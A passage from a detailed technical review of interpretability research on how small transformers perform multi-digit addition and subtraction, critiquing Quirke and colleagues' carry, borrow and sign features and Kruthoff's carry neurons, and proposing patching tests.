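| P11L0H1 | ST_3 combined with the carries from all columns to its right | Depends on D3 and D'3; supplies a carry bit for A5 |
| P11L0H2 | ST_4 | Depends on D4 and D'4; supplies a carry bit for A5 |
| P14L0H1 | Carry from the tens, corrected with information from P10 | Computes the tens carry afresh and uses the value from P10 only where the two differ; affects A2 |
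| P15L0H1 | SC_0 | Responds to a carry from the units; changes A1 by 1 |
| H0 and H2 of layer 0, at P12 to P16 | SA_4 to SA_0 | Sum their digit pair; affect the matching answer digit |

Quirke and colleagues judge all these results consistent with Hypothesis 3. The rows for SA and SC_0 match their claims well, but the other rows only partly support theirs.

The architecture makes part of the table's description of P10L0H1 and P11L0H1 impossible. Both heads are in layer 0, where heads read only embeddings, so neither can use a value computed by another layer-0 node at an earlier position. To calculate TriAdd(ST_1, ST_0), P10L0H1 would have to read all four digits itself, but in patching experiments it responded only to D0 and D'0. P11L0H1 likewise responded only to its own pair. Another component must combine the columns, and only a layer-1 head can bring results from P8, P9 and P10 to P11.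 The table includes no tests of layer-1 heads, so this evidence did not cover the central step of the algorithm, resolving a carry across several columns.

It is also unclear whether the feature has two values or three. ST has three, but the results describe a "carry bit", which has two. To tell these apart, a patch would have to swap a digit sum of 9 with a digit sum of 8. For example, in both 445+555=1000 and 435+555=990, the units carry and the hundreds sum to 9, but the tens sum to 9 in the first question and 8 in the second. Copying the output of P9L0H1 from the second question into the first should change A3 from 1 to 0 if the head supplies ST_1, because ST_1 changes from U to 0. If the head supplies only SC_1, the answer should stay the same, because SC_1 is 0 in both questions. None of the results in the table compares a sum of 8 with a sum of 9.

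Quirke and colleagues' main evidence for three values comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which projects a head's outputs onto the few directions in which they vary most. They plotted one dot per question and coloured it by the expected value of ST. For several heads, including P8L0H1, P9L0H1 and P11L0H2, the three colours formed separate clusters. For P10L0H1 and P15L0H1, according to the earlier version, the plot could show two or three states, and the pseudocode would work with two after small changes. Both of these heads read the units column, where ST has only two possible values, so they are consistent with Hypothesis 3.

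However, PCA does not show which differences the later layers use. A head that sent the plain digit sum would also separate the colours, because sums up to 8, sums of 9 and sums of 10 or more would lie next to one another in that order. Clear gaps between the clusters would be evidence against this explanation if the plotted questions covered every possible sum.

In the 2026 revision, Quirke and colleagues use activation patching on four models and conclude that the carry of each digit pair is a "binary make-carry", computed at the position where the model reads the pair. But the revision also uses three clusters under PCA as a criterion for finding ST nodes. Both can be true if a head's output distinguishes three cases but the next step at that position extracts only whether the pair carries.

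A model could not add correctly using binary carries alone. SC has the same value in each column of 445+555 as in the matching column of 435+555, yet only the first sum has a carry into the thousands. The models get such questions right, so they must distinguish a sum of 9 from a sum of 8 somewhere. "TriCase" is therefore a fair name for a distinction the network as a whole has to make. It is much less certain that any one head passes all three values to the layers that use them. The network may instead use separate signals for a carry and for a sum of 9, which would be closer to Hypothesis 1 than to Hypothesis 3.

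The behaviour of P14L0H1 supports this. Patching showed that, to get A2 right, the model calculates the carry again from D1 and D'1, although the pseudocode already places the resolved carry at P10. It uses the P10 value only when the two carries differ, which happens only when the tens sum to 9 and the units carry. This is equivalent to "SC_1, or else SS_1 and SC_0", the formula for the same carry under Hypothesis 1. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model learns the simple version early, when it is enough for about 90% accuracy, and adds the correction later.

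### Searching for the same features in other models

A map of one model might be specific to its training run, so Quirke and colleagues automated the search. In the 2026 revision, their program looks for nodes that could perform each sub-task for each digit. A candidate has to attend to the right digits, be at a position where the result is still useful, and show the expected structure in its output, such as three clusters for ST. It also has to fit the order of the algorithm, so a node for SV_1 must come after the nodes for ST_1 and ST_0. The six-digit model has more than 30 such ordering constraints. The program then ablates each candidate to check that this causes the predicted kind of damage.

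Of the 46 models, 29 gave fewer than ten wrong answers in a million. Of these 29, 27 were trained on addition or on both operations, and the search found every required sub-task, in a permitted order, in all 27. The maps of the largest models lack labels for some of the heads that use the carries.

A model could meet the accuracy threshold and still fail on all of the longest cascades, because they are so rare. In a six-digit sum, a carry runs from the units through five columns whose digits sum to 9 in about 4.5 of every million random questions (0.45 × 0.1⁵). Quirke and colleagues reduce this risk by adding many cascades to the training data and, in the earlier version, by testing on hand-made edge cases.

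Finding the same layout 27 times is good evidence that these models route information in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that the features are named correctly, because most of the criteria would also hold under Hypothesis 1. Any accurate model has to read each digit pair before using the result, and ablating the nodes that read it should damage the digits that depend on it. Only the three-cluster criterion is specific to ST, and a head that sent SC and SS together would also meet it. Searching for the features of a deliberately wrong algorithm, or running the search on models that fail on cascades, would show how easily the program reports features that a model doesn't have.

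The ablation step also depends on how the test questions are classified. In the earlier version, Quirke and colleagues label each node with the simplest class of question, from S0 to S5, that the model gets wrong when that node is ablated. They say that they order the classes by how many digits a carry cascades through, but the frequencies they list fit an ordering by how many digit pairs carry on their own. For five digits they give about 5% for S0 and 2% for S5, which match 0.55⁵ and 0.45⁵. When all five pairs carry on their own, no pair sums to 9, so no carry can cascade. If the classes follow those frequencies, a node labelled S5 may have nothing to do with cascades.

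The models differed mostly in which nodes did which work. Different models used different heads at the early positions for the same sub-task. Some used two heads per digit for SA, and others used one. Some kept SC for certain digits even though ST makes it redundant, while others relied on ST alone. Longer training could reduce the number of useful nodes. A five-digit model used 30 heads and 16 MLP layers (counted per position) after 15,000 training steps, while another with the same seed used 22 heads and 15 MLP layers after 40,000. A finding such as "P8L0H1 computes ST_2" therefore applies only to one trained model.

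Quirke and colleagues describe the common properties as invariant in every accurate model, but the evidence for them varies in scope. The search covered the whole family of models, whereas the claims that each digit's carry is binary and that several redundant heads deliver the resolved carry come from detailed work on four models with six and eight digits, two trained on addition and two on both addition and subtraction.

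### Patching the resolved carry

Quirke and colleagues studied those four models in detail to learn how the network resolves a carry across several columns and brings it to the answer, a step that the earlier table had left untested. Besides activation patching, they used edge path-patching, which replaces only what one node sends to one other node and leaves what the first node sends elsewhere unchanged, so it can test a connection as well as a component.

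The questions 555+448=1003 and 551+442=993 illustrate what their main test can establish. Both have the same base sums SA in every column (9, 9 and 3), but only the first has a carry from the units. In the first question, replacing the carry signal that reaches the position predicting A3 with the signal from the second should change A3 from 1 to 0 and leave the other digits unchanged. Using the signal from 559+449=1008 instead should change nothing, because its units also carry, even though their base sum is different. Quirke and colleagues found this pattern in their own tests.

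This is much stronger evidence than the earlier ablations. An ablation that makes A3 wrong shows only that A3 depended on the node in some way. Here the answer changes when the carry changes and stays the same when other properties of the question change, as it should if the name SV is accurate. This supports a claim about the signal that arrives at the answer position, but it doesn't show that TriAdd produced that signal, because the formula of Hypothesis 1 gives the same value as TriAdd for every question.

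Quirke and colleagues also gradually changed the input to the node that adds the carry to the digit, from its no-carry value to its carry value. The effect appeared abruptly instead of growing steadily. They found the same in addition models of five, six, eight, ten and thirteen digits and in the mixed models. An answer digit read off as the highest-scoring token would flip at a single point even if the scores changed gradually, so this result is informative to the extent that the underlying scores also jump.

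The published algorithm has resolved every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign, but the trained models do this later. In these models, each pair's own carry is available early, but the resolved carry appears only where the model reads it for the answer. The delay is two tokens in models with five or six digits and three tokens in those with eight. Carry information is present at the equals sign, but the answer positions take theirs from the nodes near the end of the question. The 2026 algorithm therefore adds correctly and agrees with the models on which carries matter, but agrees less closely on when the models resolve them.

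The delivery is also redundant, since no single node was necessary for it. This conflicts with the earlier version, in which Quirke and colleagues reported that ablation showed both P9L0H1 and the MLP layer after it to be necessary. Their pseudocode calculates most early carries in one place, so if it were right, ablating that place would break every question that depends on those carries. With redundant heads, the model still answers many of those questions correctly.

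The two findings are partly compatible. Removing a node may cause errors on enough questions for the search to detect the predicted damage, while the model still correctly answers most questions that use the same carry. In that case, the node contributes to the feature but doesn't implement it alone. A name such as "the ST_2 head" then suggests a more exclusive role than the tests support, and "one of the heads that deliver the carry from column 2" would be more accurate.

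### Keeping only the mapped nodes

Redundancy is less of a problem for the keep-only test. With only its 48 mapped nodes out of 152 kept, the five-digit addition model retained 0.94 of its original accuracy under mean ablation of the rest and 0.62 under resample ablation. Random sets of 48 nodes scored 0.00 under both. With only their mapped nodes kept, the six-digit and eight-digit mixed models retained 0.89 and 0.92 on addition questions under mean ablation, though the maps did much worse on subtraction. Each result comes from one seed per model.

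The random sets are a weak baseline. If the model needs as few as ten particular nodes, fewer than one random set in 100,000 will contain all of them. Also, many of the 152 nodes are at positions where the model does nothing useful. In the five-digit model of the earlier version, only nine positions mattered. Random sets drawn from the useful positions, or the map with a few nodes left out, would be a harder test.

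The gap between 0.94 and 0.62 shows that the other 104 nodes have an effect. If nothing on the map responded to them, random values would do no more harm than averages. Some of them may carry information that the map omits. Others may matter only because the mapped nodes rely on a steady input from them, so a random value acts as false information.

Even the score of 0.94 is little evidence that the mapped nodes handle long cascades if the test questions were random. A model that used only SA and SC would get about 83% of random questions right, so the mapped nodes must handle most carries that pass through a single 9. But only 1.35% of random five-digit questions have a carry that reaches two or more consecutive 9s, and the one-layer model, which fails on those, still scores 98.7%. The 48 nodes could therefore get every such question wrong and still reach 94%. Scoring the nodes separately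 on carries that pass through two, three and four 9s would show whether the map includes the mechanism that required the second layer.

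## Subtraction: difference, borrow and sign features

Subtraction is harder than addition for a model that writes its answer from left to right, because the answer can be negative. In the format that Quirke and colleagues use, the sign is the first token of the answer, so the model has to compute which number is larger before it outputs any digit. The sign can depend on the last digit of the question. For example, 325−321 is +004, but 325−329 is −004. The sign also affects every later digit, since the digits of a negative answer are those of the second number minus the first.

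The paper's subtraction algorithm is modelled on its third hypothesis for addition, with MD, MB and MV in place of SA, ST and SV. It also needs a reversed difference (ND) and two features for reading the sign and the operation.

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| MD_n | (D_n − D'_n) mod 10 |
| MB_n | 1 if D_n < D'_n, 0 if D_n > D'_n, U if they are equal |
| MV_n | MB_n combined with the MB of every column to its right |
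| ND_n | (D'_n − D_n) mod 10 |
| SGN | attends to the sign token of the answer |
| OPR | attends to the "+" or "−" in the question |

MV combines columns with TriAdd, as SV does.

### Two worked examples

For 325−129=+196, the features have these values:

| Column | Digits | MD | MB | MV | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5, 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 | A0 = 6 |
| Tens | 2, 2 | 0 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | A1 = (0−1) mod 10 = 9 |
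| Hundreds | 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | TriAdd(TriAdd(0, U), 1) = 0 | A2 = (2−1) mod 10 = 1 |

MV2 is 0, so the leftmost column doesn't need to borrow and the answer is positive. Each digit is MD for its column minus the borrow from the column to its right. Quirke and colleagues write that exchanging the feature names turns the addition algorithm into the subtraction algorithm, but the borrow must also be subtracted where addition adds the carry, because adding the borrow here would give the wrong answer, 316.

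For 325−329=−004, the hundreds digits are equal too:

| Column | Digits | MD | ND | MB | MV | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5, 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | A0 = 4 |
| Tens | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | U | 1 | A1 = 0 |
| Hundreds | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | U | 1 | A2 = 0 |

This time MV2 is 1. The first number is smaller than the second, so the sign is negative and the digits come from ND. If the algorithm had kept using MD and subtracting the borrows, it would have produced 996, which is 1000 − 4.

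### Reading the borrow in a negative answer

MB describes the borrows in D − D', but a negative answer requires the borrows in D' − D. In D' − D, a column borrows when its digit from D is larger than its digit from D', which is when MB is 0. The example 325−329 doesn't show this, because 329−325 needs no borrow.

In 129−325=−196, the units digits are 9 and 5, so MB0 is 0, yet finding the size of the answer means computing 325−129, where 5−9 needs a borrow. From right to left, ND is 6, 0 and 2. Because the tens digits are equal, the borrow changes the answer's tens digit from 0 to 9 and continues to the hundreds digit, which becomes 2−1 = 1. If the algorithm treated MB0 = 0 as "no borrow", it would answer −206.

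The earlier version of the paper describes this reversal for a feature named MT, which has the same three values as MB in the 2026 revision. When the answer is positive, a first digit smaller than the second means there is definitely a borrow, and a larger one means there is definitely not. When the answer is negative, these meanings are swapped. The 2026 description of the algorithm mentions only the choice between MD and ND.

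Equal units digits also need a rule. ST counts a units sum of 9 as 0, but MB has no such exception. MB0 is therefore U whenever the units digits are equal, which happens in one random question in ten, and MV0 stays uncertain. If the two numbers are identical, every MV is uncertain, including the one that should determine the sign.

Copying the exception from addition would fix only the positive answers. In 325−335=−010, the units digits are equal. If MB0 were therefore 0, reversing it for the negative answer would create a borrow that doesn't exist, and the result would be −000. The value U has to survive until the sign is known, and then count as "no borrow" for either sign:

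sign = "−" if the leftmost MV is 1, otherwise "+"

positive answer: A_n = (MD_n − b) mod 10, where b = 1 if MV_{n−1} = 1, otherwise 0

negative answer: A_n = (ND_n − b) mod 10, where b = 1 if MV_{n−1} = 0, otherwise 0

The units digit has no column to its right, so b is 0 there. With these rules, the features give the correct answer to every question.

The rules also suggest that "borrow" isn't quite the right name for MV. MV_n compares the two numbers from digit n down to the units and depends on whether that part of the first number is smaller than, equal to or larger than the same part of the second. This comparison becomes a borrow only in combination with the sign. In a close question such as 325−329, the sign depends on the last digit, so the digits available to a node in the middle of the second number don't yet determine which reading will apply.

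Activation patching could show whether a node supplies a borrow signal or a comparison of the digits. In 345−129=+216, swapping in the units signal from 349−123 should remove a borrow and give +226. In 129−345=−216, swapping in the units signal from 123−349 should also remove a borrow and give −226. The first number's units digit goes from smaller than the second's to larger in the first swap, and from larger to smaller in the second. If the same node produced both effects, its output would be a comparison that later parts of the network use differently depending on the answer's sign.

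### Conflicting definitions

The main text of the 2026 revision defines ND as (D'_n − D_n) mod 10, but the glossary in its appendix defines it as (D_n − D'_n) mod 10, which is the formula for MD. The main text must have the formula the algorithm needs, because with the glossary's ND, 325−329 would end in 6 instead of 4. The glossary also gives NB, the borrow for negative answers, the same formula as MB.

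The duplicated formulas seem to have affected the test questions. In the earlier version, Quirke and colleagues sort positive-answer questions into classes M0 to M4 by the number of columns that borrow, and negative-answer questions into N1 to N4. They mark N0, which would need no borrow, as not applicable. Under the glossary's definition N0 would be empty, because a negative answer always has at least one column with D_n < D'_n. But if NB means a borrow in D' − D, N0 contains questions such as 111−222=−111. The N classes therefore appear to count columns where the first digit is smaller, and those columns don't generate a borrow in D' − D. A node that matters only for the higher N classes may have little to do with borrowing.

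The search for nodes would probably not have revealed that the formula was wrong, because a node that reads D_n and D'_n, and whose removal damages A_n in negative answers, fits both definitions of ND.

The two differences also contain the same information, because ND_n = (10 − MD_n) mod 10. If a node supplies one, the next MLP layer can convert it to the other. A node that has both labels in a map may therefore be performing only one calculation.

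### "Greater than" and the sign

The earlier version includes a second candidate for determining the sign, a two-valued feature called GT ("greater than"). Its main text defines GT_n as 1 if D_n ≥ D'_n and 0 otherwise, while its glossary uses > instead of ≥. To compare whole numbers, Quirke and colleagues propose a rule that starts from the left. The first number is at least as large as the second if the leading GT is 1, or if it is 0 and the next GT is 1, and so on down to the units. (The printed formula, for four digits, also lacks a term for the tens.)

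The rule incorrectly ranks 19 above 20. GT1 is 0 because 1 is less than 2, but GT0 is 1 because 9 is greater than 0. The rule uses the units comparison even though the tens digits already determine which number is larger.

No other rule based on GT alone would work. With the ≥ definition, 10−11 and 20−11 both have GT values of 1 and 0, although one answer is negative and the other positive. With the > definition, 19−20 and 29−20 have the same problem, since both have values of 0 and 1. A comparison should move to the next column only when the digits are equal, but GT groups equal digits with one of the other two cases, whereas MT distinguishes all three. The earlier version calls both approaches valid, but GT is valid only if the model has a separate signal for equal digits.

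Even so, the search found both MT and GT in every mixed model. It tested for GT by checking whether ablating a node changed the sign of the answer. Any node on the path from the digits to the sign could pass, including one that computes MT, so the test identifies nodes that affect the sign, not what they compute. Usually one node received both labels. In the published map of a six-digit mixed model, MT and GT share a head for digits 0, 1, 2 and 4, but for digit 3 they are in different heads at the same position. Quirke and colleagues take such differences as evidence that a model can learn a different valid method for each digit. But GT alone isn't a valid method, so the labels more likely refer mostly to one signal.

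A patch could test whether a node supplies MT or only GT. The hundreds digits are equal in 325−329=−004, while the first number has the larger hundreds digit in 425−329=+096. With the ≥ definition, GT2 is 1 in both questions, but MT2 differs. Copying the node's signal for the hundreds column from the second question into the first should turn the sign positive if the node supplies MT and change nothing if it supplies only GT.

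The same problem affects the other subtraction features to different degrees:

| Feature | Main evidence for a node | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|
| MD, ND | reads D_n and D'_n; ablation damages A_n | passing on the two digits |
| MB, MT | reads D_n and D'_n early enough for the result to be useful; ablation causes the predicted errors | passing on the digits or their plain difference |
| GT | ablation changes the sign | MT, or any other step towards the sign |
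| OPR, SGN | attends to the operation or sign token; ablation causes errors | any use of that token |

In the 2026 revision, Quirke and colleagues list the sub-tasks that every accurate mixed model contains. For subtraction, the list includes MD, ND, MB, OPR and SGN, but not MV, although the algorithm needs MV to determine the sign. In the earlier version, they conjecture that MLP layers calculate MV with functions like TriAdd.

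### Few accurate subtraction-only models

Most of the evidence about subtraction comes from models that also add. Seven of the 46 models only subtract, and just two of these gave fewer than ten wrong answers in a million. The earlier version lists a six-digit subtraction model with no errors and a ten-digit one with 6,672. Quirke published the ten-digit model with the same set of files as the accurate models, including a features.json, so having that file doesn't mean that a model has a complete and correct algorithm.

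The low success rate doesn't prove that small networks can't learn subtraction. The ten-digit subtraction model had two layers with three heads each, like the addition models, whereas most mixed models had three layers with four heads each. Subtraction did use more of the network, though. The ten-digit subtraction model used 101 heads, counting a head once for each position where it is useful, compared with 44 in a ten-digit addition model trained for fewer steps. Choosing between two sets of answer digits could explain part of the difference.

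The hardest subtractions are those where the sign of the answer depends on the units digits alone, as in 325−329. Random test questions rarely include them, just as they rarely include long carries. They make up about nine in a million random six-digit questions, and fewer than one in a hundred million ten-digit questions.

### The same nodes for addition and subtraction

Quirke and colleagues trained 9 mixed models from scratch and initialised 14 others with the weights of an accurate addition model. They copied these weights into the first two layers and first three heads of a model that was usually larger, then trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. They wanted to know whether the model would build subtraction on top of the addition circuit or separately.

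They ablated the nodes of one such model and recorded which kinds of question it then answered less accurately. The model used 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the addition model.

| Kind of question | Nodes that matter | Of these, inserted from the addition model | Of these, not inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 |

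Most of the inserted nodes now serve subtraction as well as addition. A map in the same version shows that 39 of the 48 inserted nodes help with two or three kinds of question. If that map and the table describe the same model (the map shows 98 nodes in use instead of 96), then between 24 and 29 of the inserted nodes must serve all three kinds. The nodes that were not inserted matter more often for subtraction than for addition, as we would expect if the model needed extra parts for the new operation.

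Quirke and colleagues conclude that many nodes became polysemantic. Heads that supplied SA in the addition model now supply SA, MD and ND, and some that supplied SC now supply SC, MB or NB. They suggest that a node such as the one for A2 has no information about the kind of question, so it writes all three possible base values to the residual stream and a later step picks the right one.

The ablations support the claim that nodes are reused more strongly than the claim that those nodes calculate sums and differences. A head that only passes on the digits D2 and D'2 would be needed for all three kinds of question. All the heads labelled SA, MD and ND in the published map are in layer 0, where a head with fixed attention weights can only add together a separate signal from each digit. The map also places the OPR and SGN heads in layer 0, at the same positions. The following MLP layer would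 then receive the digits, the operation and the sign together, and could calculate the one value it needs.

Patching the whole output of such a head can hardly show whether it writes three separate results, because the three base values together almost determine the digits. SA and MD alone determine both digits, except that 5 could be added to each. For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (6, 7) both have SA = 3, MD = 9 and ND = 1. To show that the head writes three separate results, a researcher would have to find one part of its output that changes only the sum and another that changes only the difference.

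Quirke and colleagues provide a little more evidence from models they trained while restoring the inserted addition weights to their original values every 100 steps. A six-digit model in which they restored only the useful heads got 3 addition and 8 subtraction questions wrong per million. Another six-digit model, in which they also restored the MLP layers, got 17 and 3,120 wrong. We would expect this if the heads mostly move digits, which both operations need, while the MLP layers do the operation-specific arithmetic. However, there was only one run of each kind, and the second model had three heads per layer instead of four. Both models also had two additional layers that were free to learn subtraction.

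Some of the reuse may be inherited from the addition model used for initialisation. With the same size, seed and number of training steps, a six-digit mixed model initialised from addition used 72 heads, counted by position, while one trained from scratch used 54. Both used 26 MLP layers and were almost free of errors, so training evidently leaves in place some inserted nodes that a more compact model wouldn't need. But polysemantic nodes also appeared in mixed models trained from scratch, so inheritance can't explain all of the reuse.

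### Reading the operation and the sign

Unlike MD and MB, OPR and SGN are defined only by which token a head attends to. The claim that these heads select the answer is a separate hypothesis.

A model needs OPR to distinguish 325+129=+454 from 325−129=+196, which have the same operands and the same answer sign. It does not strictly need SGN, because the leftmost MV determines the sign and later positions could use that value directly. Quirke and colleagues found that the models attend to the sign token instead. In the six-digit map, one head attends to both the operation and the sign at each position that predicts a digit from A5 to A0.

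A researcher could test SGN without intervening inside the network by writing "−" after "325−129=" and letting the model continue. If the model uses the sign token to select the digits, it should switch to ND and the reversed borrows and output −804. If it relies on its own comparison of the numbers, it should output 196 after the incorrect sign. The two predictions differ in every digit. The model would never have seen such a prompt in training, so an answer that matched neither prediction would be hard to interpret.

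The earlier version of the paper relied mainly on attention patterns and ablations to explain how the model chooses the operation, and it left how the MLP layers combine the signals to future work. In the 2026 revision, Quirke and colleagues tested this choice causally and report a score of 0.96. In the example above, moving the operation signal from the addition question to the subtraction question should change the units digit from 6 to 4. The digits and the sign can't account for this change, because they are the same in both questions. A high score is therefore good evidence that the signal selects the operation, but it doesn't show whether the network selects among three finished values or calculates only the one it needs.

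The mixed models also appear to use a shortcut for the sign. Quirke and colleagues found that the models rely on calculations at P0, where only the first digit of the first number is available. They suggest that the models treat a first digit of 8 or 9 as evidence that the answer is positive, even though this is sometimes wrong. With random numbers, the answer is positive about 85% of the time when the first digit is 8 and 95% when it is 9. Guessing the sign from the first digit alone would be right for about 75% of all subtraction questions.

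The architecture guarantees part of this account, because nothing at P0 can depend on any other digit. But ablation doesn't show that the node predicts the sign. It might only prepare the first digit for later heads that compare it with D', which an exact algorithm could also do. If the model uses the shortcut, the P0 signal should push the sign in the expected direction even when the other digits are held fixed. Patching in the P0 signal from a question that starts with 9 should then make "+" slightly more likely, beyond any effect on the comparison of the first pair of digits. An accurate model must still be able to override this signal, since 900000−950000 starts with 9 and has a negative answer.

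### Nodes missing from the subtraction map

In the keep-only test, the maps of the mixed models did well on addition but lost much of the computation for subtraction. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained under mean ablation.

| Mixed model | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 digits | 0.89 | about 0.5 | about 0.37 |
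| 8 digits | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The search found a node for every sub-task on its list in both models, yet in the eight-digit model, a map with all the expected labels lost four fifths of the accuracy on positive answers. Finding a node for each sub-task is therefore a weak test of whether a map is complete.

The mapped nodes still did more than calculate MD. If the test questions were random and the score counts whole answers, a circuit that ignored borrows would get about 5.5% of positive six-digit answers and about 1.7% of positive eight-digit answers right. Even the lowest score in the table is far above that, so the mapped nodes must handle many of the borrows.

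Accuracy fell more on negative answers in the six-digit model and on positive answers in the eight-digit model. One possible reason is that some of the nodes missing from the maps help determine the sign. Replacing their outputs with averages could bias a model towards one sign, causing errors on answers that should have the other. Counting how many of the wrong answers had the wrong sign would test this.

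Quirke and colleagues traced the shortfall to nodes that can be removed one at a time without damage, but not together, like the two heads of an OR gate. A search that selects only nodes whose individual ablation causes damage can miss these nodes, and the keep-only test then removes them all at once. When they returned about ten such nodes to the set they kept, the models retained at least 0.94 of their subtraction accuracy.

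This recovery shows that the missing part of the computation was small and can be located. How strongly it supports the completed map depends on how the researchers chose the nodes. If they chose nodes because restoring them raised the score, they would need to check the result on new questions. Adding ten random unmapped nodes would be a useful comparison.

The recovery also doesn't show what the restored nodes compute. Patching them as a group gives better evidence of their function, because redundant nodes can't compensate for one another when they all change together. The group test scored 1.00 and the null control scored 0.00, so the effect is not a by-product of patching many nodes at once. This result supports a claim about the group as a whole, but individual labels such as "the MB1 head" would need further tests that separate the nodes.

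The two models have different weak points, and each was trained from one seed, so it isn't clear how many nodes a third model's map would miss or whether the missed nodes would mainly affect positive or negative answers.

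## Single neurons that carry, subtract or set the sign

The models in the preceding sections seem to do much of their arithmetic in the MLP layers, but researchers mostly ablated each of those layers whole. Even a small transformer has a hundred or more neurons per MLP layer, and they may do different jobs. In two studies of small models, researchers looked for neurons with specific jobs within the layer. The first study was a search for neurons that add a carried 1, and the second for neurons that determine the sign and size of a difference.

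### The neurons that add a carried 1

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained two-layer models, with two heads and 128 neurons per layer, to add three-digit numbers whose sum stays below 1000. Most of the models were encoder-only, so every position could attend to every other and the model output all three answer digits at once, at three "=" tokens. Six training runs on 30% of the 500,500 possible questions all reached perfect accuracy.

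Kruthoff splits addition into four steps: add the digits in each column, check whether the sum reaches 10, decide which columns receive a carry, and add the carried 1. In this account, layer 0 does the first two steps, the heads of layer 1 do the third, and the final MLP layer does the last.

The evidence for layer 0 comes largely from PCA plots. After this layer, the questions group by whether a column sums to at least 10, with sums of 9 set apart. Like the PCA plots of ST, these plots don't show whether later parts of the model use the distinction. Kruthoff tested layer 1 by zero ablation. The table shows the share of hundreds digits (A2) and tens digits (A1) that remained correct, averaged over the six runs. Bold marks the digits that should receive a carry.

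| Question type | Example | Decision head removed: A2 | A1 | Final MLP removed: A2 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123+456 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Tens carry | 162+271 | **1.0** | 0.49 | **0.14** | 0.99 |
| Units carry | 127+235 | 0.58 | **1.0** | 0.89 | **0.10** |
| Both carry | 167+275 | **1.0** | **1.0** | **0.14** | **0.01** |
| Units carry, tens sum to 9 | 147+255 | **1.0** | **1.0** | **0.12** | **0.0** |

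Without the final MLP, the models got at least 86% of the bold digits wrong, and adding 1 to the wrong digits made nearly all of them correct. Most other digits were unaffected. This is strong evidence for the last step, because the location and size of the errors match the claim.

The "decision head" is the layer-1 head whose removal did more damage. Without it, the models still made every necessary carry but also added many false ones. Kruthoff concludes that the models become unsure. But the results for the uncertain digits varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.38, so an average near 0.5 may combine runs that rarely add a false 1 with runs that nearly always do. In runs that nearly always add one, a zero output from the head acts as a "carry" signal in the later layer, so zero ablation inserts false information. Patching in the head's output from a question without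 a carry would show whether the head can also switch a carry off.

To find the neurons responsible within the final MLP, Kruthoff selected those that were more active on questions with a carry than on questions without one, then set them to zero. In the main model, this removed about 86 of the 128 neurons. Accuracy stayed at 1 for sums that need no carry and fell to 0 for the others, and adding back the missing 1 restored it to 1. Other models gave less clear-cut results:

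| Model | Neurons removed | Accuracy without a carry | Accuracy where a carry is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | about 86 of 128 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on 10% of the questions | about 64 of 128 | unaffected | 0.57 |
| Wider MLP layers | about 282 of 512 | 1.0 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Decoder-only | about 92 of 128 | 1.0 | 0.00 to 0.27 |

In the second model, the remaining neurons or other parts of the network still added more than half of the carries, so the selected neurons were not the whole mechanism.

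The selection rule explains part of the result. It favours neurons that are inactive on questions without a carry. These neurons output zero when inactive, so zeroing them changes nothing on those questions, and the model will probably still answer them correctly. The rule does not guarantee that the model will get the other questions wrong, or that the wrong digits will be exactly 1 too low.

Kruthoff does not report a control that removes random neurons. In the main model, this control might not tell us much, since removing the entire layer has nearly the same effect as removing the selected neurons. It would be more useful in the model with 1,024 neurons per MLP layer. In most runs of that model, removing the whole layer damaged all kinds of sums, but Kruthoff could identify about 650 neurons that mattered for carrying. If removing 650 random neurons also damaged all kinds of sums, that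 would show the selection had isolated something specific to carrying.

The sets are also large, between half and three quarters of the layer. One reason to expect many neurons to take part is that a carry has to turn a 3 into a 4 in one question and a 9 into a 0 in another. At the tens digit, where all ten cases occur, the neurons cannot do this by always adding the same vector to the residual stream. That vector would have to raise the score of 4 relative to 3, of 5 relative to 4, and so on, up to 0 relative to 9, so each score would have to rise relative to itself. The neurons must therefore respond to the base digit as well as to the carry. A single neuron in a group that carries may help only when the carry is added to a 3 or a 4. Kruthoff removed the neurons only as a group, so their individual roles remain unknown.

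*NCPU* (2026) describes a much more concentrated case in non-transformer networks that add binary numbers. In each of three models, zeroing a single hidden channel breaks exactly the additions that need a carry. But only ten of the 8-bit test questions need no carry, so the evidence that additions without a carry still work is weak.

### Larger models, and a carry direction without a carry role

The same division of labour appeared in a two-layer model for four-digit sums. Removing the entire final MLP reduced accuracy to 0 wherever a carry was due, and adding the missing 1 restored it. A three-layer model mostly followed this pattern, but Kruthoff found no single decision head in it. Without its final MLP, that model still got 99% of tens digits right when the units carried and the tens summed to 9, so an earlier component must add the 1 in that case.

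One model did not fit this pattern. Kruthoff trained it on the three-digit data plus 100 six-digit sums, and it answered 93% of six-digit questions correctly. Removing its final MLP hurt performance on every kind of sum except those with carries in the first three digits, nearly the opposite of the earlier result. Kruthoff also applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a weight matrix, to the weights leading into that MLP. Neurons important for carrying still separated from the rest along a leading direction, which suggests that the MLP had the same role as before, contrary to the ablation result.

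Kruthoff also tested three pretrained language models with about seven billion parameters on 1,000 four-digit sums. Removing a pair of attention heads lowered accuracy from 0.33 to 0.17 in Alpaca, from 0.87 to 0.30 in Llemma and from 0.85 to 0.34 in Zephyr. The heads had the staircase attention pattern, and Kruthoff tried pairs until one affected accuracy, so some drop was bound to appear. PCA plots of Llemma show an MLP layer regrouping questions by whether they require a carry. Kruthoff calls these results "suggestive evidence", which seems right, because the tests ablated no neurons and removing the heads may just deprive the model of the digits.

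### Reading a head's effect on a neuron from the weights

The subtraction study starts from the weights instead. A researcher trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 neurons to subtract two numbers from 0 to 99. Each number is a single token, so 46−16=+30 has six tokens. The model therefore never receives separate digits and doesn't need to borrow. It outputs the sign at the "=" token and the size of the difference at the sign token.

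In a one-layer model, a head reads only embeddings, so its effect on a neuron follows from a product of matrices:

W_neur^h = W_E W_V^h W_O^h W_in

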